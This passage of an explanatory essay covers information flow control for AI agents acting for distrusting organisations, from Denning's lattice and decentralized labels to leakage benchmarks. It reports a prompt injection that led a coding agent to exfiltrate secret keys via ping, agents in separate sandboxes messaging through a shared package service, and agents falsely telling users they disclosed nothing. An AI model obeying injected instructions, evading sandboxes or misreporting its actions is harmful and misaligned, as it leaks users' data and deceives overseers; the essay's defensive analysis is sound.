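# Information flow control among AI agents that serve mutually distrusting principals

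## Agents with different principals, and why access control is not enough

Information flow control (IFC) is a branch of computer security that controls where data may go after a program has read it. An IFC system labels each piece of data with a policy. The label stays with the data and with anything a program computes from it, and the system checks the label before releasing a result. Researchers worked out the basic theory in the 1970s, largely for military computers, where a single authority sets the rules for everyone. In decentralized information flow control (DIFC), which dates from 1997, each person or organization sets labels on its own data, and nobody else can loosen them. This work is now relevant to AI agents because agents working for different companies exchange messages, often with no intermediary that all the companies trust.

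### Agents, principals and mutual distrust

An agent is software in which a language model reads a task, takes in outside information and requests actions through tools, such as opening a file or sending a message. A principal is a person, organization or role on whose authority an agent or program acts. If a hospital runs a purchasing agent, the hospital is its principal.

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents, sorts sessions by how many principals they have. A session is single-principal if every agent in it answers to the same principal, perhaps through an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work to other agents). It is multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent in it and none of them has authority over the others' agents. In the paper's main example, an engineer named Alice has an agent that sets out to fix a bug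 in two files of a shared codebase, while another engineer, Bob, has an agent that rewrites the same two files plus a third. A shared principal would decide between the two plans, but these agents don't have one, so Alice and Bob have to agree, or fall back on an arbiter or a rule that they accepted beforehand.

Mutual distrust is a stronger condition, which holds when no principal relies on another, or on a common authority, to protect its data. Alice and Bob probably don't meet it, because they are on the same team and are likely happy to let their employer's security staff protect all their data. MPAC also gives each session a coordinator, which puts all changes in order and rejects unregistered senders, so the participants must all trust at least the coordinator.

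Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, consider agents that belong to different, mutually distrusting organizations and cooperate without central oversight. They argue that existing defenses assume a common trust anchor, such as a single log of all messages or an overseer who can replay the traffic. Separate organizations have neither, and legal and privacy rules stop them from simply pooling their logs. Provenance is also lost, because a language model mixes its inputs so thoroughly that data it has processed can no longer be traced to the organization it came from.

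Ko and colleagues also describe how an outsider can assemble a secret from harmless pieces. A contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks its personnel agent who earns the most there. The two answers together reveal a named person's exact salary. This can happen even if the company blocks all outside access to its salary table. The paper offers scenarios of this kind without measurements, and the salary example is an old attack from database security. Still, Ko and colleagues thought the problems serious enough to urge a halt to large-scale deployment until they were solved.

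### What MCP and A2A do

Deployment went ahead, mostly on two open standards. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an AI application to servers that offer tools, documents and prompts. When the application calls a tool, both the input and the output follow a described format. MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

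Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google originally developed, connects independent agents. An agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills, address and security requirements. Another agent reads the card and sends the first agent a task. The first agent carries out the task behind its own endpoint, perhaps over many turns and with private information that the requester never sees. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organizations back the standard, and it runs in production in supply chains and financial services.

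Qian and colleagues hold that both protocols assume a single principal, but A2A's backers describe it differently. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes agents coordinating "across organizational boundaries", and Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant's agent ordering an urgent ingredient from suppliers' agents. The two sides are mostly talking about different things. A2A clearly carries messages between companies, but Qian and colleagues say it lacks a way for two peers of equal standing to settle a dispute, since one side of an A2A task assigns the work and the other performs it.

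For the protection of data, that dispute matters less than what the protocols secure. A2A deployments encrypt their connections, and agents can sign their cards so that others can detect tampering. The July MCP release tightened the checks that a client makes on the server that issues its credentials. All of this settles who is calling whom. None of it governs what the recipient does with the data afterwards. The data company Eon ran into a neighboring gap when it moved three parts of its in-house assistant behind A2A. As its engineer reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance for a second person to check the answer. (Eon would choose A2A again all the same.)

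### A hospital, a supplier and a planner

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent, H, needs a price and a delivery schedule for surgical gloves, and a glove supplier has its own agent, S. H and S each send private figures to a planning agent, T, run by a third company. T then sends both of them a plan with a price, quantities and dates.

H tells T the most the hospital will pay, $40 a box, and how many days of stock it has left. The hospital doesn't want S to learn either figure, because S could use it to charge more. It also doesn't want T to pass the figures on to other suppliers.

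The supplier S tells the planning company T its lowest price of $31 a box and its factory's spare capacity. S wants to keep both facts from H and from T's other clients, some of which compete with S. T wants to keep its planning method and its data on other clients from both H and S.

Everybody wants the plan, and T cannot make one without reading the figures from both sides.

### What happens after permission

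Systems usually protect data with access control, which checks whether a program has permission before it opens a file. In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of the field, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) point out that such checks restrict the release of information but not its propagation. Once H has let T read the $40 ceiling, T can copy it into a message to S or keep it for next year's negotiation. Access control won't prevent either, because the system checks permission only when T opens the file. Encryption has the same limit, since it protects the ceiling only until T decrypts it.

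Access control cannot identify the programs that will not leak H's data, which are exactly the programs that already obey an information flow policy. H therefore cannot rely on it to give permission only to those programs. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, add that such trust has to be transitive, so H would have to trust T, every program to which T hands the data, and every program that receives it after that. This is manageable in a small system, but in a large one nobody knows all the programs involved.

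Agents make matters worse because the program holding the permission contains a language model that an attacker may be able to manipulate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker hides an instruction in a code file. The agent follows it, reads secret keys from a configuration file, and runs `ping`, a network command that needed no human approval, with the keys written into the address. Looking up that address delivers the keys to the attacker's server. The agent had permission both to read the file and to run `ping`, so checking each action separately does not catch the flow of data from one to the other.

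An IFC system would label the keys when the agent read them, and would block the lookup because data with that label may not go to an outside server. This assumes that the label stays attached to the data as the model processes it, which is itself a hard problem to solve. In the glove example, the hospital's policy would stay attached to the $40 figure in T's working memory and would also apply to any message that T derives from it.

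### Denning's lattice

Labels are only useful with rules for comparing and combining them. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) supplied these rules. In this model, every piece of data belongs to a security class. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. The join, A ⊕ B, is the class of any result computed from data in A and data in B.

The arrow has to be transitive: if data may go from A to B and from B to C, then it may go from A to C. Otherwise two legal steps would add up to an illegal one. The join has to be the least restrictive class that can take in both inputs:

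- A → A ⊕ B, and B → A ⊕ B
- if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C

A program may then send a value it computed from inputs in classes A₁, …, Aₙ to a destination of class B only if A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B. Under a few technical conditions, including a finite number of classes and a lowest class for data such as constants, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two members have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

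The simplest lattice is the military ranking of unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, in which information may flow only upward. In Denning's other example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each class is a set of those categories. A report that draws on medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial} and may go only to places whose class includes both categories. Purely medical data may not flow to a purely financial file, or the other way round, because neither class contains the other.

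Denning pointed out that transitivity makes a sequence of operations secure if each operation is secure. In a chain of agents, nobody therefore has to inspect the whole chain, as long as every hop is checked.

So far the labels protect confidentiality by restricting where data may go. Integrity labels do the reverse and record who may have influenced the data. If S slips a sentence into its message telling T's model to favor large orders, an integrity label on the plan would show S's influence. Sabelfeld and Myers note that the symmetry is imperfect, since a program can also ruin integrity without any outside influence, by computing the wrong answer.

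### Noninterference and the ways around it

The standard definition of full confidentiality is noninterference, which means that changing the confidential inputs never changes anything an unauthorized observer can see. The test is to imagine running the system twice with different secrets and ask whether the observer could tell the runs apart.

The glove plan fails this test. Suppose T sets the price at $35.50, halfway between the hospital's ceiling and the supplier's floor. If the ceiling had been $42, the price would have been $36.50, so H's secret affects what S sees. If H knows T's method, it can double $35.50 and subtract its own $40 ceiling to get the supplier's exact floor, $31, even though T has broken no promise and quoted nobody's figures. Strict noninterference would forbid the plan, so any usable system needs a controlled way to release some information, called declassification.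 Myers and Liskov acknowledge that a model that includes declassification does not satisfy noninterference.

Other leaks are less visible. Denning's example is the statement `if a = 0 then b := 0`, where b starts out nonzero. Anyone who then looks at b knows whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through a program's choices without the secret itself being copied. An agent can easily produce one. Suppose T asks S about emergency delivery only when H has less than five days of stock. Even if the request doesn't mention stock, S learns something about it from whether the request arrives.

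Implicit flows are hard to police while a program runs because not sending a message can also leak information, and it leaves a monitor nothing to inspect. Sabelfeld and Myers attribute the difficulty to the fact that confidentiality depends on every possible run of a program, while a monitor observes only one. They prefer to have a compiler examine every branch in advance, which requires program code with branches in it.

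A covert channel is a way of passing information that the label rules do not govern. Sabelfeld and Myers list several, including how long a computation takes, whether it finishes, whether it uses up a shared resource and how much power it draws. S might guess at the hospital's situation from how long T takes to reply. Denning set covert channels aside, and Myers and Liskov left out timing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts a similar case from OpenAI's internal evaluations, in which agents in separately sandboxed runs communicated through a shared service that supplied software packages. The sandbox builders had blocked direct connections but had not treated the package service as a way to send messages. Any claim that a system keeps a secret therefore assumes something about what the other side can observe.

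### Why a single label authority does not fit

In the military arrangement, one authority defines the levels, decides who has clearance for what, and downgrades documents when they no longer need to be secret. Those levels don't protect the two companies in the glove example from each other. The hospital's ceiling and the supplier's floor are both "secret", so each company needs secret clearance to handle its own figure, and that clearance would also let it read the other's.

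Denning's sets of words solve part of this problem. If the hospital's data is in the class {H} and the supplier's is in {S}, neither can read the other's. But the plan draws on both, so it belongs to {H, S}, and neither company may read the plan it asked for until somebody loosens the label. Central authority becomes a problem at this step, because a lattice can represent the interests of separate organizations quite well but doesn't determine who has the right to make exceptions. T's company can't have that right, since H and S are protecting themselves from T among others. A regulator or industry body could in principle, but it would need to judge every release of every company's data, and all three companies would have to trust it as a common authority, which their mutual distrust rules out.

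Myers and Liskov gave the sources of the data the right to loosen its label. Each owner sets its own policy inside the label and can loosen only that part, so a result that draws on several sources becomes public only when all of them agree. One of their examples closely resembles the glove case. Medical researchers want to run patient data through someone else's statistics package. The researchers don't want the package to leak the patient data, and the package's owners don't want the researchers to obtain the statistical database inside it. The output carries both restrictions until the package's owners lift theirs. The researchers can then read the output, and the owners never have to release the database itself.

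The 1997 design assumes that all the programs run on a trusted platform, which H and S lack. Myers and Liskov wrote that the design would not work well across large networks whose machines deserve different levels of trust. T runs on its own company's servers, so the hospital and the supplier need some reason to believe that those servers check labels at all.

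## What agents disclose to one another when labels are not enforced

If nothing enforces labels, the language model determines what goes into each message. A label can still reach the model as text, such as a line at the top of a document, but the model may not follow it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much agents disclose in this situation. Most of them used models that stronger ones have since replaced, so the comparisons within each study are more useful than the exact rates, which are probably out of date.

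### A label as a line of text

In *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, Mahapatra (2026) tested how a sensitivity label changes what a model sends to another agent. In each trial, an agent read a customer record through MCP and then either sent a message to a remote agent over A2A or stopped. The record began with "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY", with "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE", or with no label. The rest of its text stayed the same, including six tracked values: a name, an email address, a phone number, an account number, an internal note and a login credential. A trial counted as a disclosure if the message contained any of the six word for word.

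Four models each handled ten invented records four times under each label, for a total of 480 trials. The table gives the number of trials with a disclosure.

| Model | Confidential | No label | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

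Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed tracked values much more often when the label was public, almost entirely because it sent more messages. This effect appeared in all ten records. Claude sent 5 messages when the record had no label and 37 when the label was public, and every message contained a tracked value. Luna sent a message in at least 36 of 40 trials whatever the label, but copied values only from records labeled public.

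It is unclear whether the confidential label reduces disclosure. The three OpenAI models disclosed nothing from unlabeled records, so adding the label could not lower their counts. Claude's count fell from 5 to 1, but seven of the ten records showed no difference, and Mahapatra doesn't treat the drop as evidence either way. One likely reason for the few disclosures without a label is that the agent's standing instructions already forbade sending confidential, internal or sensitive content without explicit authorization, and a model can recognize a customer's phone number as sensitive without a label. Measuring the label's effect would require a setup in which models often share unlabeled records.

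The zeros also apply only to exact copies. Luna sent 38 messages about confidential records, and Mahapatra did not measure whether any of them paraphrased the records.

I think these results show that a label given to a model as text is only advice. The difference between models is better evidence for this than the 37 out of 40 result, because the public label permitted those disclosures. With the same label and instructions, Terra disclosed nothing and Claude disclosed something almost every time. An enforced rule would permit or block the same data whichever model was running. Claude also sent values from one confidential record, which enforcement would have stopped. One case is too few to estimate a rate, but it shows that a text label doesn't guarantee confidentiality.

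A false public label may be the more serious risk. In a decentralized system only the owner can loosen a label, but here anyone able to edit the first line of the record could. Mahapatra did not test forged labels, but a model cannot determine from the text alone who wrote that line.

### Negotiating with something to hide

Mahapatra's remote agent never asked for anything, but agents that work for different parties usually have to keep talking until they agree, and some of what they know bears directly on the deal. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) built 200 negotiations of this kind, each with three to seven agents and no attacker. In one of them, a power company, a public commissioner, a solar firm and an environmental group negotiate over connecting renewable energy to the grid. The commissioner, Ben, needs a quick deal because of a planned data center, which is covered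 by a nondisclosure agreement. Ben's agent tells the power company's agent that a huge new project is coming.

In some runs, the agents received a list of items they must not disclose and the penalties for disclosing them. In others, they had to work out for themselves what was sensitive. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged whether a reader could infer each private item, fully or in part.

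Telling agents exactly what to keep secret lowered leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. With these explicit instructions, agents running on GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of their private items, the lowest rate of the five models. Claude Opus 4.1 leaked 31.6%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.7% and GPT-4 56.0%. Without the instructions, the rates ranged from 35.1% for GPT-5 to 61.4% for GPT-4. (The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate with explicit instructions, but the results table gives 25.0%.)

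Most of these leaks were hints. Full disclosures made up 5 percentage points of GPT-5's 25.0%. Hints are hard to avoid in a negotiation, as with the glove price. Ben's agent could stay silent about the data center and still hint at it by insisting on an early deadline. Labels couldn't prevent such hints without also blocking ordinary offers.

The agents gained little from what they revealed. Even without the secrecy instructions, agents running on GPT-4 reached agreement in 13.5% of negotiations and those on GPT-5 in 5.3%, while those on Claude and Llama never did. Juneja and colleagues also scored how many of a task's requirements the last proposal met, and this score tended to rise with leakage.

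### When the other side wants the data

In *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025), a user's assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package with a hostile outside service agent, which tries to learn more than it needs by giving plausible reasons for its questions. The benchmark has 611 such attempts to extract private data, across 12 invented users.

On the travel tasks, the attempts succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-5, 68.0% against Grok 3, 67.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 53.4% against o3-mini. Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked least, at 32.5% and 27.6%.

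GPT-5 had the lowest leak rate in MAGPIE and the highest in ConVerse. The percentages aren't comparable, since MAGPIE counts the share of private items that a reader could infer and ConVerse counts successful attempts to get a particular item. But the reversal makes me doubt that any single figure can describe how discreet a model is. Claude Sonnet 4's results also varied with the type of attack. Attempts to make it take unauthorized actions or choose options against the user's wishes succeeded only 4.3% of the time on the travel tasks, but more than half of the attempts to extract private data succeeded.

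An agent may also leak little because it did less of its task. Claude Haiku 3.5 completed about 65% of the required parts of its travel plans, compared with 97% for GPT-5. A fair test also has to penalize agents for withholding information that the task requires. *Capable but Careless* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer by listing, for each scenario, the items that the agent's message must include and those it must leave out.

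ConVerse also sorts private data by how relevant it is to the task. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the insurance tasks, attempts succeeded 58% of the time on unrelated data, 83% on data that was related but unnecessary, and 94% on data that the outside agent needed only in a less precise form. An estate agent, for example, needs to know that a buyer wants room for visiting family, but not that the buyer's parents-in-law fly in from Vancouver every month.

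This is a problem for labels that cover whole documents. One email in the benchmark contains both the number of bedrooms a couple wants and the date of their fertility appointment. A single label on that email would either withhold the number of bedrooms or release the appointment date. The alternatives are to label smaller pieces or to release only a less detailed version. Simply prompting the model to write that version may backfire. *AgentSocialBench* (2026), which tests agents serving different people in a social network, found that instructions on how to make sensitive information more abstract caused agents to discuss it more.

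### Leaks that the user never sees

Most privacy checks examine an agent's final answer because that is what users see. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) also recorded what agents passed to one another before producing it. They wrote 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private fields but needed only three. A coordinating agent and a worker agent carried out the tasks on five models from 2024. A channel counted as leaking if it carried at least one unneeded field.

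Across 4,979 runs, final answers leaked 27.2% of the time, shared memory 46.7% and messages between the agents 68.8%. Messages leaked more often than final answers for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, 3.3% for answers and 28.1% for messages, while GPT-4o's rates were 17.2% and 76.8%. In a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model, the inputs that agents sent to outside tools leaked in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

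In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the final answer was clean but a message or memory entry contained something it shouldn't have. Checking only the final answers misses these leaks, so it can be misleading that splitting the work between two agents seems to improve privacy by that measure. A single agent doing the same tasks leaked in 43.2% of its answers.

The paper's breakdown shows that messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without any attack, because the agents passed along more context than the job required. This contradicts a passage in the paper that attributes the high leak rate for messages to the attacks included in part of the benchmark.

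Both agents in AgentLeak work for the same organization, so in many of these "leaks" a hospital's worker agent receives a patient detail it didn't need. That may break data protection rules, but the detail hasn't left the hospital. If the hospital's agent sent the same message to T, the planning company's agent, it would disclose the detail to another company. Models might be more careful with outsiders, but AgentLeak doesn't test this, and the ConVerse results give little reason to expect it.

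AgentLeak also compared asking a model to protect privacy with enforcing it. On tasks without attacks, a privacy instruction cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and memory only from 31% to 29%. A filter on final answers cut leaks there to 1% but left leaks in messages and memory at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a program that masked unneeded private fields before they reached another agent or the memory. In 120 tasks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

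That is encouraging for enforcement, and the drawbacks look tolerable. But the experimenters had already written down which fields each task needed, which gave the program an advantage. With H, S and T, somebody would have to decide that, and the three companies may well disagree. Rephrasing is another problem, since about 82% of the leaks the team classified were paraphrases, such as saying that a balance exceeds $50,000 instead of giving the exact figure. Searching for exact strings misses these, which is another reason to interpret Mahapatra's zeros cautiously.

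Ordinary access control doesn't fully prevent these disclosures either. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker could obtain private employee records through four of five models from 2025 even with access control in place.

A user also cannot rely on the agent's own report of what it disclosed. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that operate a web browser, whose choices on a site can reveal a private fact through an implicit flow. In 34.5% of 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user in its final answer that it had disclosed no personal details or account information. This happened with all six models tested.

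### Shared memory with labels that one path ignored

Any labels discussed so far were text for the model to read. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) examined MemClaw, a commercial service that stores labels and is supposed to enforce them. Their own group built it. Each customer has an account, called a tenant, and divides its agents into fleets. The writer of a memory can restrict it to one agent, a fleet or the tenant.

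The test used four fleets of six agents within one tenant. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself. All 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets. Of the 192 searches, 164 should have found nothing, but 72 of those (44%) returned the secret. The search filter did better in another experiment, where agents from other fleets made 80 searches for newly stored facts and found none of them.

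Fetching a memory directly by its identifier was worse, because an agent with a low trust level could read a memory from another fleet, which the service's rules forbade. The service identified the agent correctly, but the code that handled the request ignored the agent's identity and checked only the tenant. (The paper also reports that all 164 forbidden fetches succeeded, but those used a key with access to the whole tenant, so they don't measure this fault.) The operator fixed the code the next day. In a repeat test, all 36 attempts by low-trust agents to read across fleets failed, and all 36 by agents with enough trust succeeded.

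I find this case instructive because the labels were correct. The service accurately recorded who wrote what in all 50 chains of four linked memories that the team traced. It had the information it needed to refuse the request, but one code path didn't check it. Denning's guarantee depends on checking every step, including those that don't seem to send data anywhere.

The boundary between tenants matters most for mutually distrusting principals, because the hospital and the glove supplier would have separate accounts. Margalit and colleagues report that the service enforces this boundary on every path, but they ran all their measurements inside one tenant and leave testing across tenants to future work. The evidence so far shows that the boundaries between one customer's own agents failed and then improved, but the only support for the boundary between customers is the operator's assurance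 that it is enforced.

### Personal agents start talking

Agents acting for different people seem to have begun messaging each other in September 2026. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) reproduces posts by two users of Instinct, a personal assistant. One asked their Instinct to get a Netflix code from their sister's Instinct. The other had theirs contact a boyfriend's Instinct to plan a surprise.

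These are users' own accounts, and the first is partly a joke about never having to speak to one's family again. Press coverage is better evidence that the product exists than that these exchanges took place. Writing for the technology site Android Authority, Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, describes using Instinct to manage email, track flights and handle daily tasks, and reports being impressed but worried about privacy. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says completing a task may include engaging third parties on the user's behalf, which is broad enough to cover another person's agent.

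In Hylak's example, a roommate's agent should be able to ask whether Hylak recently bought dish soap, but not what Hylak's most embarrassing purchase ever was. Answering either question requires the same tool, which lists past orders, so tool permissions can't allow one and block the other. Hylak concludes that security will have to move into the model, which must learn the social conventions about who may know what.

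The point about permissions is right, and it describes a long-standing limit of access control. But the conclusion relies heavily on the models' judgment, and they did badly at this kind of judgment in ConVerse and AgentSocialBench, though newer models may well do better. A label system would instead mark the order history as Hylak's, keep the roommate off the list of readers, and let Hylak approve the release of a single yes-or-no answer about dish soap.

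## Labels that record whose data it is and who may read it

Before Hylak can approve the answer about dish soap, the system needs a record that the order history belongs to Hylak, which a list of permitted readers doesn't contain. Myers and Liskov's 1997 design, which they later called the decentralized label model, therefore puts both owners and readers in every label.

### A reader set for each owner

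An owner is a principal whose data went into a value. Each owner has a reader set, which lists the principals to whom that owner is willing to release the value. Take the label

{o₁: r₁, r₂; o₂: r₂, r₃}

Here o₁ allows r₁ and r₂ to read the value, while o₂ allows r₂ and r₃. A principal needs permission from every owner, so only r₂ can read it. Myers and Liskov call the principals in this intersection the effective readers. A principal that owns none of the data doesn't restrict who can read it, so the model treats that principal's reader set as containing everybody.

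In the glove example, the hospital H labels its $40 ceiling {H: H, T}, meaning that H owns the figure and that H and the planner T may read it. The supplier S labels its $31 floor {S: S, T}.

When T computes a plan from both figures, the plan gets the join of the two labels, which these papers write with the symbol ⊔. The join keeps every owner and intersects the reader sets owner by owner:

- owners(L₁ ⊔ L₂) = owners(L₁) ∪ owners(L₂)
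- readers(L₁ ⊔ L₂, o) = readers(L₁, o) ∩ readers(L₂, o) for each owner o

H owns no part of the supplier's floor, so its reader set there counts as everybody, and intersecting that with {H, T} leaves {H, T}. The same happens with S's reader set. The plan's label is

{H: H, T; S: S, T}

and its only effective reader is T. H can't read the plan because S's reader set doesn't include H, and S can't read it because H's doesn't include S.

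If S now adds H to its reader set, the label becomes {H: H, T; S: H, S, T}. The effective readers are then H and T, so the hospital can read the plan. S still can't read it until H adds S to its own reader set. T cannot make either change, because it is a reader and not an owner. If T also wanted to protect its planning method, it would label the method {T: T}. The plan would then have three owners, and H would need permission from both S and T to read it.

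S makes this change only to the plan, and its $31 floor keeps the label {S: S, T}. The join never prevents an owner from relabeling its own part, so an owner can wait for a result and release the result instead of the raw data. The label guarantees that S agreed to the release, but S has to judge whether the price reveals its floor.

### Tightening a label

Any program can tighten a label, which Myers and Liskov call relabeling by restriction, but only an owner can loosen its part of one. A change from L₁ to L₂ is a restriction, written L₁ ⊑ L₂, if L₂ keeps every owner in L₁ and gives none of them new readers. L₂ may add owners or drop readers. A program can copy a value into a variable only if the variable's label is at least as restrictive as the value's.

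Data leaves the system through output channels, and everyone who can read a channel must be an effective reader of the data sent through it. A message from T to the hospital is an output with one reader, H, so the system blocks it as long as S's reader set does not include H.

Because this check comes at the output, a program can safely compute with data that nobody may read. Myers and Liskov (2000), in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, give the example of Bob, who uses a tax program called WebTax. Bob's figures carry the label {Bob: Bob}. WebTax also uses a private database that belongs to Preparer, the firm behind the program, and carries the label {Preparer: Preparer}. The intermediate results carry both policies, so nobody may read them. Once WebTax has finished the form, the part of the program that has Preparer's authority removes Preparer's policy. This leaves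 {Bob: Bob}, so Bob can read the form but WebTax can't send it to anyone else.

If the planner ran on a machine that both companies trusted, H and S could likewise leave T out of their reader sets and still get a plan. They have to include T because the planner runs on servers belonging to T's company, and whoever controls a machine can read what is on it. Myers and Liskov accept the same limit, acknowledging that Bob could steal the database if WebTax ran on his computer.

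The 2000 version also changes the join. A label becomes a set of policies, each with one owner and one reader set, and the join is the union of the two sets of policies, so the same owner can appear twice. This matters when a principal stands for a group. Suppose one value allows a group to read it, another value with the same owner allows only Amy, and Amy belongs to the group. Intersecting the two lists of names leaves no names, but keeping both policies in the label lets Amy read the result because she satisfies each of them.

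### The medical study

In the 1997 paper's medical study, a value's label changes several times. A patient's record starts with the label {patient: patient, hospital}. A small program with the patient's authority removes names and other identifying details. It then replaces the patient's policy with one the researchers own, {researchers: patient, researchers}.

The researchers want to run the data through the statistics package, so they change the label to {researchers: researchers, package}. The package can read the records but can't pass them on, since it isn't an owner. It combines them with its own database, which has the label {package: package}, and the result carries

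{researchers: researchers, package; package: package}

Only the package can read the result until the package removes its own policy, which lets the researchers read it. When the researchers publish the study, they remove their policy too, which leaves the empty label {}.

The label loosens four times, and each time a principal changes one of its own policies. The model doesn't determine whether these changes are wise. Myers and Liskov note that publication is acceptable only if the study has enough patients that nobody can extract information about any one of them. The patient stops being an owner at the first step. After that, the patient's privacy depends on whether the extracting program removed the right details and on what the researchers decide.

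### What a bare reader list loses

A simpler label would list only the effective readers. The hospital's ceiling would be labeled {H, T} and the supplier's floor {S, T}. The plan's label would be the intersection of the two, {T}.

A label that records only the effective readers allows and forbids the same outputs as the full label until some owner loosens a policy. This is because the effective readers of a join are always the intersection of the effective readers of its inputs.

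The difference appears when the hospital asks for the plan. The list {T} shows that H may not read it, but not whose consent is missing. Several quite different labels reduce to the same list. (R is a rival glove supplier.)

| Full label | Bare reader list | Whose consent H needs |
|---|---|---|
| {H: H, T; S: S, T} | {T} | S |
| {H: H, T; R: R, T} | {T} | R |
| {H: H, T; S: S, T; R: R, T} | {T} | S and R |
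| {T: T} | {T} | T |

A system that has only {T} can either refuse every request or let somebody override the list. Whoever could override it would be a common authority, which mutually distrusting companies don't have.

Myers and Liskov point out that adding a list of owners next to the list of readers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the supplier, S, agrees to let an auditor, A, see the plan. Under the full label {H: A, H, T; S: S, T}, the hospital, H, has already agreed, so A can read the plan once S agrees. Under {H: H, T; S: S, T}, the hospital has not agreed, so A still can't read it. If the system keeps only one list of owners and one list of readers, both labels become owners {H, S} and readers {T}, and the system can't tell whether S's consent is enough.

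The problem is worse for the tax form, whose bare reader list is empty. No rule can remove Preparer's restriction from an empty list and restore Bob as a reader.

If all the data in a system belongs to one owner, H, labels don't need to record whose data it is. H's reader set is the whole policy, and H decides whether to change it.

### Labels as sets of categories

Four systems from 2005 to 2008 recorded ownership differently and applied labels to whole running programs, or processes, rather than to the variables inside a program, as Myers and Liskov do. In *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues (2005) credit Jif, the programming language that implements Myers and Liskov's model, with the idea that different principals can own different parts of a label. Asbestos dropped Jif's central record of which principal may act for which.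 HiStar and Flume developed the approach further on single machines, and DStar extended it to networks.

In all four systems, a label consists of categories. A category is a single restriction with no built-in meaning, and the process that creates it owns it. DStar has the simplest rule, the one in Denning's example of medical and financial records. Data with secrecy label L₁ can flow to a process with label L₂ only if L₂ contains every category in L₁ (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008, *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control*).

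Suppose the hospital's agent creates a category h and the supplier's agent creates a category s. The ceiling is labeled {h} and the floor is labeled {s}. To receive both figures, T must add both categories to its own label. The plan it sends out then carries {h, s}, so an ordinary process with an empty label can't receive it.

Ownership relaxes the rule. A process that owns the categories in a set O may ignore them, so the system removes them from both labels before comparing what is left:

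L₁ can flow to L₂, given O, if L₁ − O can flow to L₂ − O

The hospital's agent owns h, so it can remove h from the plan's label, but that leaves {s}. Because the agent's own label is still empty, it can't receive the plan until a process that owns s removes s. The supplier's agent can't do this because the h in the plan's label prevents it from receiving the plan. S can instead give ownership of s to a small release program that runs beside T with h already in its label. The program receives the plan and sends on a copy labeled {h}, which the hospital's agent can read.

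HiStar offers a working example of such a program. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues (2006), in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, ran a virus scanner of more than 40,000 lines on a user's private files. The scanner carried a category that kept it from sending anything to the network. A program of 110 lines owned the category and reported the scan result to the user. A bug in the scanner could therefore not leak the files, as long as those 110 lines were correct. (Covert channels remain, as in every system of this kind.)

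HiStar's labels are slightly more expressive than DStar's because they assign a numerical level to each category. Information may flow only if the level stays the same or rises in every category. With the extra levels, an owner can either forbid others to read a file or allow them to read it but not pass it on.

### Where the readers went

T does not appear in the plan's label {h, s}, because in these systems processes hold the right to read and the labels on data do not record it. The clearest example is Flume, an extension of Linux. *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) describes Flume's rules as Jif's with readership and ownership separated. Flume calls each category a tag and defines two rights for each tag t. The right t+ lets a process add t to its secrecy label and so receive data marked t, while t− lets it remove t and so release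 the data.

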